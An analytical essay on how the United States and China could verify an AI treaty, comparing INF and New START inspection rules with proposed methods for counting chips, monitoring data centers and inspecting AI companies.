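Model weights are the most dangerous thing for a leading state to expose. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever copies it gets the result of the whole training run without paying for the chips. But an inspector can measure how long a run took and how many chips it used without opening the weights, so negotiators could bar inspectors from accessing those files.

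Algorithms are harder to protect, because an inspector can remember an idea. If algorithms improve threefold each year, and China's lag of about six and a half months were due entirely to algorithms, full access to American methods would help Chinese developers as much as having 1.8 times their present compute. The true figure is probably lower, because the American advantage in hardware presumably explains much of the lag.

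China's developers may even be ahead in some methods, since they have had to manage with fewer and weaker chips. An American laboratory that learned those methods could apply them to much more hardware. That would hurt China unless its developers had already published the methods. Even the first row of the table is dangerous for the follower, because an American inspector who noted the serial numbers of smuggled chips could help the Commerce Department trace the dealer and cut off the supply.

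If inspections stop at the racks, then, the follower may well be the more exposed of the two. Reading code and work logs is worse for the leader. An inspection regime that gives both states the same access can favor either one, depending on which records that access covers. (Engineers are also working on ways to check a training run without showing the inspector its contents.)

### How much is still secret

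AI Frontiers argues that whole-lab inspection would do little harm to the leading companies, because states can already steal their secrets. Employees move between companies, publish their research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government can bribe or threaten an insider, break into the network or tamper with hardware before it arrives.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this is a claim that X is hardly higher with inspection than without it. The United States loses nothing when a Chinese inspector sees a method that Chinese intelligence already has. The reasoning is sound, but AI Frontiers gives no measure of how much foreign governments have stolen. Theft is also slow, patchy and risky. A thief may get the code for one experiment without the notes on the forty that failed, while an inspector with a password can read both and ask the engineer what happened. The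 argument also weakens as companies improve their security, which they have strong reasons to do with or without a treaty.

The United States also reveals more than China does simply because it is more open. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War, American officials thought their open society put them at a disadvantage against the closed Soviet Union, so the United States favored inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. If China can already learn a good deal about American laboratories from the press and from people changing jobs, the United States would learn more than China from equal inspection.

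Washington also has a lot to learn from inspections, because outside estimates may be missing some of China's compute. A government that doesn't know how far ahead it is has to plan for the worst case, and may race against a rival that is further behind than it fears. An accurate count could prevent that. It could also show that China is closer than Washington thought, which would be unwelcome but useful to know early.

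The follower can also benefit from being inspected. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognized that inspection would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack. China could have a similar interest in inspection if Washington were considering sabotage or tighter export controls because it overestimated a Chinese AI project. Inspection would not help China in this way if the project were as advanced as Washington feared.

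### Dual-use technology

The West German case comes from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of why states manage to control some technologies with both military and civilian uses but not others. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an observer can tell the military uses from the civilian ones. If not, inspectors need more access. They also ask how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. The more widely a state uses it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector may come across.

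Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology is not very integrated with the rest of a country's military or economy. The same enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, but an inspector who visits one learns little about the country's other weapons or its industries. States have therefore accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in a "dead zone" when it is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They classify 24 technologies and place five in this zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since about 1970. The only arms control agreement they find for any of the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

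The United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and the Soviets asked to have the American Space Shuttle counted as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems.

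Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the same position, with attempts to control it facing "insurmountable challenges". They argue that inspectors could not tell a military AI system from a civilian one without access to its inner workings, and that no state will allow this for a technology it uses almost everywhere. This is an extrapolation, since AI is not among the 24 technologies. Their argument also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a cap on the size of training runs applies to every large run, whoever ordered it, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model is military.

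Coe and Vaynman mention a similar solution for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles. Spies could have spotted violations without having to distinguish army trucks from civilian ones, but the economy would have lost its trucks. A cap on training also affects civilians, because it blocks medical and commercial models above the limit. They would lose less than under a ban on motor vehicles, since states could keep using the models they have.

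The cap removes only part of the difficulty, since inspectors must still tell a training run from ordinary use of a finished model on the same chips. The integration problem also remains, because one data center may serve hospitals, banks and an army. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is somewhat encouraging. Governments agreed to inspections even though chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets. But chemical weapons had only a small role in the armed forces, which is unlikely to be true of AI.

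Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behavior instead of capabilities when a technology is in the dead zone. Each side would watch what the other does with AI without having to inspect the systems. But states would discover a breach only after the damage was done. With a rule like the November understanding on human control of military operations, they might not discover it even then.

### When a leaky deal is worth having

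Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that states probably can't control AI in general, but think a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would be easier. A project to build it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see, and the economy and the armed forces would not depend on it until it succeeded. States could also keep the chips that serve their militaries away from the big training clusters. Since both sides would gain so much from avoiding a race, they argue, states should tolerate a fairly high risk that inspections reveal sensitive information, and the trade-off "does not need to be optimal".

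They expect a race to bring war, loss of control over the AI or the end of democratic government in the winning country. They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, rather than as a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts the text and would make holding back the better choice in every case.) If p is the chance that the rival is holding back, a state expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so inspectors would only have to make compliance somewhat likely.

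The same numbers show why Snidal thinks relative gains matter less outside a prisoner's dilemma. If a state subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own, mutual restraint remains better than racing alone until that fraction reaches 80%. A government would want to break the deal only if it disliked its rival's gains almost as much as it valued its own.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, the parties can tolerate more leakage when an arms race would be more destructive. Suppose the race would waste 2 units instead of 1, with B bearing the whole loss, and new arms would still improve B's prospects by 4. The required detection rate falls from 27% to 8%, and inspection could improve A's prospects by about 1.65 instead of 0.65 before the deal failed.

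Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Companies build their most capable models to sell them, often on the same clusters that serve customers, so a superintelligence project might look much like ordinary commercial development. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less compute. The payoffs also depend on what each government believes. If a president thinks the United States can win the race and keep control of what it builds, winning alone may be worth more than 10 to him. The situation is then a prisoner's dilemma after all, and he will see every secret an inspector takes home as a loss.

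## How did the INF and New START inspections keep the burden equal?

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up on "anytime, anywhere" inspections and settled on narrower ones for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. That treaty and New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, are the best working examples of rivals inspecting each other on the same terms. Both treaties gave each side the same number of visits and restricted what inspectors could look at. The burdens were roughly equal, with some exceptions, partly because missiles are large and belong to governments.

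### Declaring and checking the INF missiles

The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and gave the two sides three years to destroy them. American negotiators had insisted on equality "both in limits and rights", according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. A total ban made the limits equal, since both sides would end at zero, but making the rights equal took more drafting.

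Each side first listed its missiles, launchers and bases, with coordinates and site diagrams. It updated the list when the treaty took effect and every six months after that. It also had to give 30 days' notice before destroying missiles and report any transfer between sites within 48 hours of completing it.

Inspectors then checked the list in baseline inspections, which had to be finished within 90 days of the treaty's start. They could visit every declared site except the missile factories. Later they could watch missiles being destroyed and confirm that a base had closed. None of these visits needed a quota, because each was justified by a declared site or a scheduled event.

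The quota applied to short-notice visits, for which the inspecting state chose the site. The number each side could make fell as there was less left to check, from 20 a year for the first three years to 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185.

On a short-notice visit, up to ten inspectors flew to an agreed airport and named the site they wanted to see. The host had to get them there within nine hours of the time set for naming it. They could then inspect it for 24 hours, or up to 32 if their escort agreed. No vehicle big enough to carry a missile could leave the site until they had checked it.

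Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a banned item, but they had no right to open anything smaller. They could measure a missile and view its exterior, but they could not look inside it. Arms controllers call such limits managed access. The US government's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* describes the short-notice inspections as a way to check Soviet compliance while protecting American and allied forces outside the treaty.

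### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Votkinsk plant, near the Ural Mountains, needed closer watching because it had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and also assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had a stage that looked alike from the outside, so a satellite picture of a closed canister leaving the plant would not show which missile was inside.

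The INF Treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years. The Americans had no comparable working plant, so the Soviet Union got the same right at a former one, Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made stages for the banned Pershing II. Lifflander (2012) recalls in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* that thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988. The Americans went to Votkinsk, which had been off limits to foreigners until then.

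The resident inspectors worked at the gates and along the fence, not on the factory floor. They weighed and measured vehicles at the main gate, while sensors covered up to two other exits. They had to let a vehicle go if it was too small or too light to carry a banned missile. If it was large enough, the host declared what was inside. If the host declared a missile, the inspectors could image the canister's contents, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened and measure the stages without removing the missile. The inspecting state paid for its resident inspectors' food and lodging, whereas the host paid those costs on short visits.

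### Counting warheads under New START

New START was harder to verify than the INF Treaty in one respect, because it capped long-range nuclear weapons instead of banning them. A single undeclared missile was a breach of the INF Treaty, but inspectors checking New START's limits had to know how many missiles there were and how many warheads each one carried.

The two governments kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons, and notified each other of changes. Every long-range missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, like a serial number. Inspectors could check a missile's identifier against the database, so a state risked a mismatch if it showed the same missile at two bases or replaced a declared missile with a hidden one.

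Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites that held only non-deployed ones. On a Type One visit to a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). The host could first put a separate soft cover over each warhead to hide its shape and surface. The inspectors could still confirm that a missile declared to carry four warheads carried no more than four.

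An inspector who checks one missile learns something about all of them because the host doesn't know which one the inspector will choose. Suppose a state has put extra warheads on one missile in five. One random inspection would miss the cheating 80% of the time, but ten would all miss it only about 11% of the time. If only one missile in fifty were overloaded, ten inspections would all miss it about 82% of the time, though cheating on that scale would matter much less. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reported that Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, told senators the inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other could uncover discrepancies.

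New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten Type One and eight Type Two, compared with 28 under START, the 1991 treaty. But one Type One visit did work that had taken two visits under START, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, so the new quota was equivalent to 28 of the old inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 70 sites open to American inspectors under START, in four former Soviet republics, and 35 under New START, all in Russia. The yearly coverage of an average site therefore doubled, from 0.4 old-style inspections to 0.8.

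### Rules that worked in both directions

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that the bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. This gives each government a reason to treat the other's inspectors reasonably, because its own bases will be inspected too. If Soviet escorts had delayed an American team at every door, American escorts could have done the same to the next Soviet team.

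Under the INF rules, both sides had to agree on the inspection equipment, and escorts examined it at the airport in front of the inspectors to make sure that it had no other use. Between visits, it stayed in a store that neither side could open alone. On short-notice visits, inspectors had to ask an escort to take any photographs, using an instant camera that made two prints, one for each government. An inspector and an escort both signed every measurement, which made it hard for either side to dispute the figures later.

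Inspectors had much the same immunity as diplomats, so the host could not arrest them or search their papers. They still had to obey local law. The host could expel anyone it judged to have broken the inspection rules, and could reject a proposed resident inspector within 20 days. A government could have abused these powers to keep out the most capable inspectors, but the other government had the same powers.

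Disputes over the INF Treaty went to the Special Verification Commission, which met whenever either side asked. New START had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Either government could block a decision in these commissions, but they were useful for practical problems. By December 1988, for example, the INF commission had produced an agreed statement on how inspections at Votkinsk should work.

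The treaties also protected each side's satellites. Under the INF Treaty, neither side could interfere with them or hide missiles from them, apart from normal cover during training and operations. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on what the satellites missed, which kept the number of visits low.

### Where the burden was unequal

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the State Department's International Information Programs office. The treaty listed nine operating bases for American intermediate-range missiles and more than a dozen for the Soviet SS-20 alone. Because both sides had the same inspection quota, Soviet inspectors could return to each American base more often than American inspectors could return to each Soviet one.

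The INF inspections at Votkinsk and Magna were formally equal, since each government had to accept 30 resident inspectors from the other. But the Americans at Votkinsk monitored a working nuclear missile factory, while the Soviets at Magna monitored a plant that no longer made the missile in question, so the Soviet side was more exposed. Russia later objected to this kind of imbalance, and New START had no resident inspectors.

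Another clause was one-sided in practice because only the Soviet Union had deployed long-range road-mobile missiles. Six times a year, either government could ask the other to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for such missiles, so that satellites could count them. The host had up to six hours to display the missiles and had to keep them on view until twelve hours after the request.

Allies carried part of the American burden. All nine American bases were in Western Europe, four of them in West Germany, so Soviet inspectors needed the consent of countries that were not parties to the treaty. To spread the load, neither side could use more than half of its yearly quota in any one host country. The allies' own weapons remained outside the treaty. Moscow had wanted to count British and French missiles, but Washington refused. West Germany promised separately to scrap its 72 Pershing IA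 missiles, and no INF inspector verified that it did, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes. (An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would have the same gap if it left out data centers that belong to American allies.)

The United States and Russia had equal inspection quotas under New START but did not use them equally. By October 2012, about four months before the treaty's second year ended, the United States had made 14 of its 18 allowed inspections and Russia had made 12, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. This kind of inequality is harmless because Russia was free to make more visits.

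### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START or New START. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. That preparation would include developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and setting up a limited early regime that states could expand. The superpowers likewise accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

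This record is weaker evidence about inspectors than it seems. The verification systems Baker discusses include satellites and radar as well as visits, and he acknowledges that there were at most a few known attempts at a serious breach. The most important involved a Russian cruise missile that violated the INF Treaty. In 2014, thirteen years after the INF inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of testing the missile, and in 2019 it gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026.

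AI chips can be counted, and unique identifiers would suit them well. But the INF rule that protected secrets by size would protect very little in a data center. A chip fits in one hand, so an inspector allowed to look inside anything that could hold one could open every cupboard and desk drawer in the building. Negotiators would need another way to limit what inspectors may see.

Counting chips would also reveal less about compliance than counting missiles did, because the INF Treaty banned the missiles themselves, whereas most proposals for AI restrict what chips do. A missile unit can't easily leave a base in the nine hours before inspectors arrive, but a data center operator can stop a forbidden training run in seconds and resume it after the inspectors leave. Surprise visits therefore work much less well for computing than for missiles, unless the chips or the network keep a record that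 the operator can't alter.

The two nuclear arsenals were also roughly equal in size, so New START's identical ceilings did not require either side to give up much more than the other. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. If a treaty capped each country at China's present level, the United States would lose about six-sevenths of its computing power.

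The INF Treaty shows that a state with more weapons will sometimes accept an equal limit. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel missiles that the United States had not yet deployed if the Soviet Union scrapped those it already had, and Moscow refused. It accepted zero on both sides in 1987, when the United States had deployed 429. The Soviet Union had a new leader by then, so the American missiles may not have been the main reason, but their removal gave Moscow something to gain that it had lacked in 1981. Likewise, the United States may not find an equal cap on computing attractive until China has something that Washington wants removed.

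AI also changes faster than missiles do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so the parties would have to keep revising their inspection procedures. They would also struggle to hire inspectors, because international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, by the same account, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

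The missiles and bases belonged to governments, which could order them opened to inspectors. Hercules was a private company, but it made missile parts for the government. Most large AI data centers belong to companies that serve thousands of customers and have promised many of them confidentiality. The United States would probably need new laws to admit Chinese inspectors, and the companies could challenge those laws in court. China has more direct control over its companies, so it could carry out the same inspection clause more easily than the United States could.

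## How could the United States and China inspect each other's data centers?

The two governments could start with methods that already exist. Each would declare its AI data centers. The other would check the list against chip makers' sales records, count the chips on site, leave cameras and meters in place, and return at short notice. It would also keep looking for undeclared sites. Each government would then know fairly well where the other's chips are, but much less about what they compute. Specialists disagree about whether foreign inspectors should work inside AI companies to find that out.

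### Declarations and the chip census

Each state would first list the location and owner of each of its AI data centers, and the number and type of chips there. It would not have to say who uses the chips or what for. A false entry is risky because inspectors can go and count, so a cheating state would more likely leave a site out. Such an omission is hard to catch because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, a state can easily show what is in a building it has declared but can hardly prove that no other building exists. Their partial answer is to account for as many chips as possible. The supply is finite, so each chip that inspectors find doing permitted work is one fewer that could be training a forbidden model elsewhere.

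A government may also fear that a full list of sites would help an attacker. Harack and colleagues suggest that the government could hand over the list in encrypted form and reveal entries gradually, or when the other side challenges one. However, a false entry could go undetected until someone asks to see it.

Inspectors need an independent total to know how many chips are missing from the declarations. Scher and colleagues would build one from several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Each government would see the complete records for its own country, while foreign inspectors would check only samples, so most customers' orders would stay private. New chips are easier to track because, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024),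 fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. They estimate that governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year.

Sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is now. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If China has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents on its territory, as the Institute for Progress's figures for 2026 imply, smuggled chips could make up 3% to 28% of them. China also can't be sure that Nvidia reports every delivery to the American government, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei. Records from TSMC in Taiwan could confirm much of what Nvidia reports, but they would not cover chips made in mainland China.

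Even a good census leaves many chips unaccounted for. Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1.4 million, roughly the ratio of Epoch AI's estimates. If the declarations omit 2% of them, 200,000 chips are missing in the United States and 28,000 in China. Either number is far above the 2,900 needed to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If the percentage is the same in both countries, China therefore has more to worry about, though smuggling probably makes the percentage higher in China.

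A state could also pretend that working chips had broken. If 30,000 of its million chips failed in a year and it reported 50,000 failures, it could secretly use the other 20,000. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction. The rival would believe the certificate only if its own inspectors watched the chips being destroyed.

### The first inspection

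Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and compare what they find with the list. Under the draft treaty, monitoring would begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by the tenth day at clusters of about 1,000, by the hundredth day at clusters of 100, and in the second year at clusters of 16. Starting on the first day is realistic only if companies install the cameras and other equipment beforehand, as the draft recommends.

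Reading every serial number would take too long. If an inspector needs two minutes per chip, checking ten million chips would keep about 170 people busy for a year. At a site that declares 20,000 chips, inspectors could instead pick 300 serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips, which would take one person ten hours. If 200 of the 20,000 chips were missing, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 were missing, the chance would be 26%, although 20 H100s are already more than the draft treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster.

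At a site with 200,000 chips, inspectors need almost the same sample size for the same 95% chance of noticing that 1% are missing, but 1% is 2,000 chips. A state with larger sites can therefore hide more chips at the same risk of being caught.

Checking a sample of the chips listed in the register can reveal missing chips but not unlisted ones. To find unlisted chips, inspectors would have to walk through the whole building, compare the racks with the floor plan and follow the cables. The cables also show which chips could work together on one training run. Inspectors would not look at screens, files or code.

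Harack and colleagues think such visits would reveal little beyond the layout, equipment and connections that inspectors came to check. Even these details can be sensitive, especially for a state that relies on smuggled chips. They advise governments to keep AI chips away from weapons and other secret equipment, so that nobody has a good reason to keep inspectors out. Sites that are already classified need separate rules.

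### How many return visits each side should get

The first count goes out of date as soon as an operator replaces a rack. Harack and colleagues would bring inspectors back when the operator changes the hardware, when the inspecting state asks to see a site, and at random times. Random visits allow a small team to deter cheating at many sites. If a state has N sites and V of them violate the agreement, the chance that n visits to different sites find at least one violation is

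1 − C(N − V, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b sites out of a. With 100 sites of which five violate, ten visits find at least one violation 42% of the time. Eighteen visits, the yearly quota under New START, do so 64% of the time.

When only one site violates, the chance of finding it is n/N. Eighteen visits would find that site 18% of the time among 100 sites but only 6% of the time among 300, so equal quotas make it easier for the state with more sites to hide a single violation. The difference nearly disappears if each state cheats in proportion to its size, because 18 visits would find at least one of 15 bad sites among 300 about 61% of the time. But a large state doesn't need to cheat at 15 sites, because one site with 20,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁵ run in about two weeks.

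The negotiators could tie the quota to the number of sites or chips instead. In this example, State A has 300 sites and 7.2 million chips, State B has 100 sites and 1 million chips, and B always accepts 18 visits a year.

| Quota rule | Visits to A | Visits to B | Chance of finding one bad site in A | Same chance in B | Chips per visit, A | Chips per visit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for both | 18 | 18 | 6% | 18% | 400,000 | 56,000 |
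| In proportion to sites | 54 | 18 | 18% | 18% | 133,000 | 56,000 |
| In proportion to chips | 130 | 18 | 43% | 18% | 56,000 | 56,000 |

The United States would probably prefer the top row and China the bottom one. If the main fear is a single hidden training run, the middle row is fairest because it gives each side the same chance of finding the run. It would still need a rule on what counts as one site, or a company could reduce the number of visits by declaring a campus of ten buildings as one site. A quota based on chips is harder to manipulate this way, but American operators would host seven times as many visits as Chinese ones.

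These percentages assume that inspectors can recognize a violation whenever they visit. A training run may last only 100 days, and if a state receives 18 visits spread over the year, about five fall within that period. The chance that an inspector visits the right site during the run is then 5% if there are 100 sites and less than 2% if there are 300. Visits at this rate would not deter a determined government unless the site also kept reliable records.

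Inspectors can do better than random selection by using other evidence to choose sites. Suppose satellite pictures or an informant narrow the search to 30 of A's 300 sites. If the bad site is among those 30, inspectors have a 60% chance of finding it in 18 visits.

Inspections can work only if the host cannot refuse them. In the draft treaty, "challenge inspections", which are visits to sites that another party finds suspicious, need the approval of the governing council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Read literally, this allows either government to block an inspection of its own sites. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model, but under that convention a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The United States and China could instead copy the INF Treaty and let each side choose the sites for a fixed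 number of visits. The fixed number would also limit the abuse that Harack and colleagues warn of, in which a state demands access to a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

### Cameras, seals and gates

Between visits, cameras could watch the racks while guards or scanners checked what left the building. Scher and Thiergart consider such physical access a substitute for hardware that isn't ready. In 2024, they expected chips that could securely prove their own location to be at least two years away. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as a government let them in. This is politically difficult because the host has to admit foreigners and their equipment to its data centers.

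Harack and colleagues would add seals that show whether someone has opened a rack, along with heat, sound and motion sensors. If properly designed, these devices can reveal tampering without revealing what the chips compute, so a host could accept many of them at little risk. Each side would want to take a sample camera apart first to check it for a hidden microphone or radio.

An operator could still switch off the power, blame a storm and move chips before the cameras came back on. The agreement could make every gap in the recording trigger a new count, and checking a sample of 300 chips would make that practical. A greater weakness is that inspectors can't tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one on video.

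### What power and network data can show

An H100 chip uses about 700 watts. If cooling and other equipment add 30%, a site with 10,000 of them needs about 9.1 megawatts. A meter reading of 12 megawatts would suggest about 3,200 undeclared chips. The operator might attribute the extra power to inefficient cooling, but inspectors could check this by looking at the cooling plant.

Power data is less useful for identifying the type of work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably tell training from other uses by power consumption if a state was trying to disguise the training. They think it might be feasible if inspectors first got temporary access to the code and could learn what power pattern each kind of job produces. More detailed readings are also risky for the host, because, as Harack and colleagues note, readings taken a thousand times a second can leak the data a chip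 is processing. Totals over longer periods don't pose the same danger, so the meter should report only those.

Inspectors can use a total for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A 10²⁵ run takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 20,000 chips has 48 million chip-hours available in 100 days, so inspectors would have to account for at least 85% of them. At a site with 200,000 chips, the share rises to more than 98%. If a developer could spread the run over a whole country with 10 million chips, it would be 99.97%, and company records are probably not that accurate. The leading state would thus have to open a larger share of its work to inspection to prove the same thing.

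Limits on network connections would reduce the need for such accounting. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters, whereas chips that answer questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing data centers into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to anything outside it. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

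Sending model updates takes far more data than sending text. One full update to a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. A connection that carries one megabyte per second can send about 250,000 tokens of text per second, but it would need 39 hours to send that one update and 44 years to send ten thousand. Developers can compress updates and exchange them less often, so the limit on connection speed would need a wide safety margin.

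Such limits would also interfere with legitimate services that send out a lot of data, such as video generation, and they would not prevent training inside a single group. At the speeds assumed earlier, 128 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ run, the draft treaty's limit, in about seven and a half months, while a 10²⁵ run would take six years. The method therefore suits a threshold at the European level of 10²⁵ much better than the draft treaty's ban.

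### Looking for undeclared sites

All of this monitoring applies only to sites that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues rate the methods for finding other sites by the number of chips involved:

| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Some use |
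| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Some use | – | – |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and informants | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use |

Large data centers are hard to hide because they need large power lines. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city. A state might try to disguise a data center as an aluminum smelter, which also needs a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every smelter. Burying the power lines would take a long time, and satellites would detect the digging.

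Inspectors have to rely mostly on documents and people for clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips, which matters because 1,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a month. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about satellites, and expect a search for buildings to work well only for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and most contain no AI chips, so a smaller AI cluster could sit inside an ordinary one. Developers may also learn to train a model across many sites. For these reasons, they would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory and use the search for buildings as a backup.

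The search can expose secrets on both sides. A detailed map of the power grid would help inspectors, but it would also help a military planner choose targets. And a state that asks about a particular building reveals some of what its intelligence services know. Suppose an engineer tells the CIA about a hidden cluster in a Chinese warehouse. If American inspectors ask to see that warehouse the next week, they may expose the engineer. They could include it in a list of 20 buildings, but this would use up the year's visits. Harack and colleagues point out that states sometimes keep quiet about a violation to avoid revealing how they learned of it, so good intelligence doesn't always lead to an inspection.

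### Should inspectors work inside the AI companies?

Counting chips and metering power can't verify every rule that the two governments might want, such as a ban on AI systems developing more capable AI systems without close human direction. Whole-lab inspection, the AI Frontiers proposal of August 2026, is meant for such cases, because inspectors working inside a company could read its messages, work logs and code.

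The inspectors could find the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were research on more capable models. They could also check how long AI agents work without supervision, and compare a model's abilities before and after further training. AI systems would help them search the company's records for anything suspicious. AI Frontiers says none of this needs new technology. Its proposal came a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed that call.

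Harack and colleagues have less confidence in evidence from interviews, whistleblowers and people who read secret material. They think these personnel-based checks are too insecure and potentially too unreliable to verify an agreement alone, but that governments could set them up quickly and use them alongside other methods. They do support sending inspectors to count chips.

Their main reason is that the host controls its own staff. It can keep anyone who knows about a violation away from the inspectors, choose loyal people for a secret project and threaten those who might talk. They consider a scheme in which employees regularly travel to a neutral place, where each can report a violation by answering yes or no. The scheme would pool the answers so that nobody could tell who had said yes, but it would fail if the people who knew about the violation were never among those who travelled.

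Inspectors who read code will remember some of it after they leave. Harack and colleagues describe a last resort in which a person studies the disputed material in a neutral facility, reports only whether it complies, and then perhaps lives in isolation for years. They admit this would be unworkable in most cases. Less extreme arrangements already exist. Microsoft and Huawei, for example, let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

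Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about interviews and whistleblower programs. They expect both to work well and point to strong precedents. The disagreement is partly about who is cheating. A company that hides a project from its own government has to worry that any unhappy employee might report it, while a government that runs the project itself can choose the staff and punish leaks. The government-run project is the more important case for a treaty between the United States and China.

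Whole-lab inspection would probably work well inside a declared company. To hide a large project there, hundreds of people would have to keep their messages, code and chip records consistent with a false story. But inspectors at that company would learn nothing about a secret team in another city. AI Frontiers relies on sales records, satellite images and electricity data to rule out such teams, so its proposal also depends on the chip census and is limited by the census's errors.

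The inspectors would also be reading logs that the company's own systems produce, so a separate check would be very valuable. Harack and colleagues show that a cheater with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has only a 1% chance of evading both, if the checks are independent. Work logs and a job register that draws on them are not independent, because a false entry in the logs also corrupts the register. A power meter that the other side has sealed would be a much better second check.

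If the United States and China had equal access to each other's employees, China would probably learn more from interviews. A Chinese researcher who reported a state project to foreign inspectors would probably risk more than an American who did the same, because China gives critics of the government less protection. Counting chips would avoid this imbalance because it doesn't depend on how freely employees can speak.

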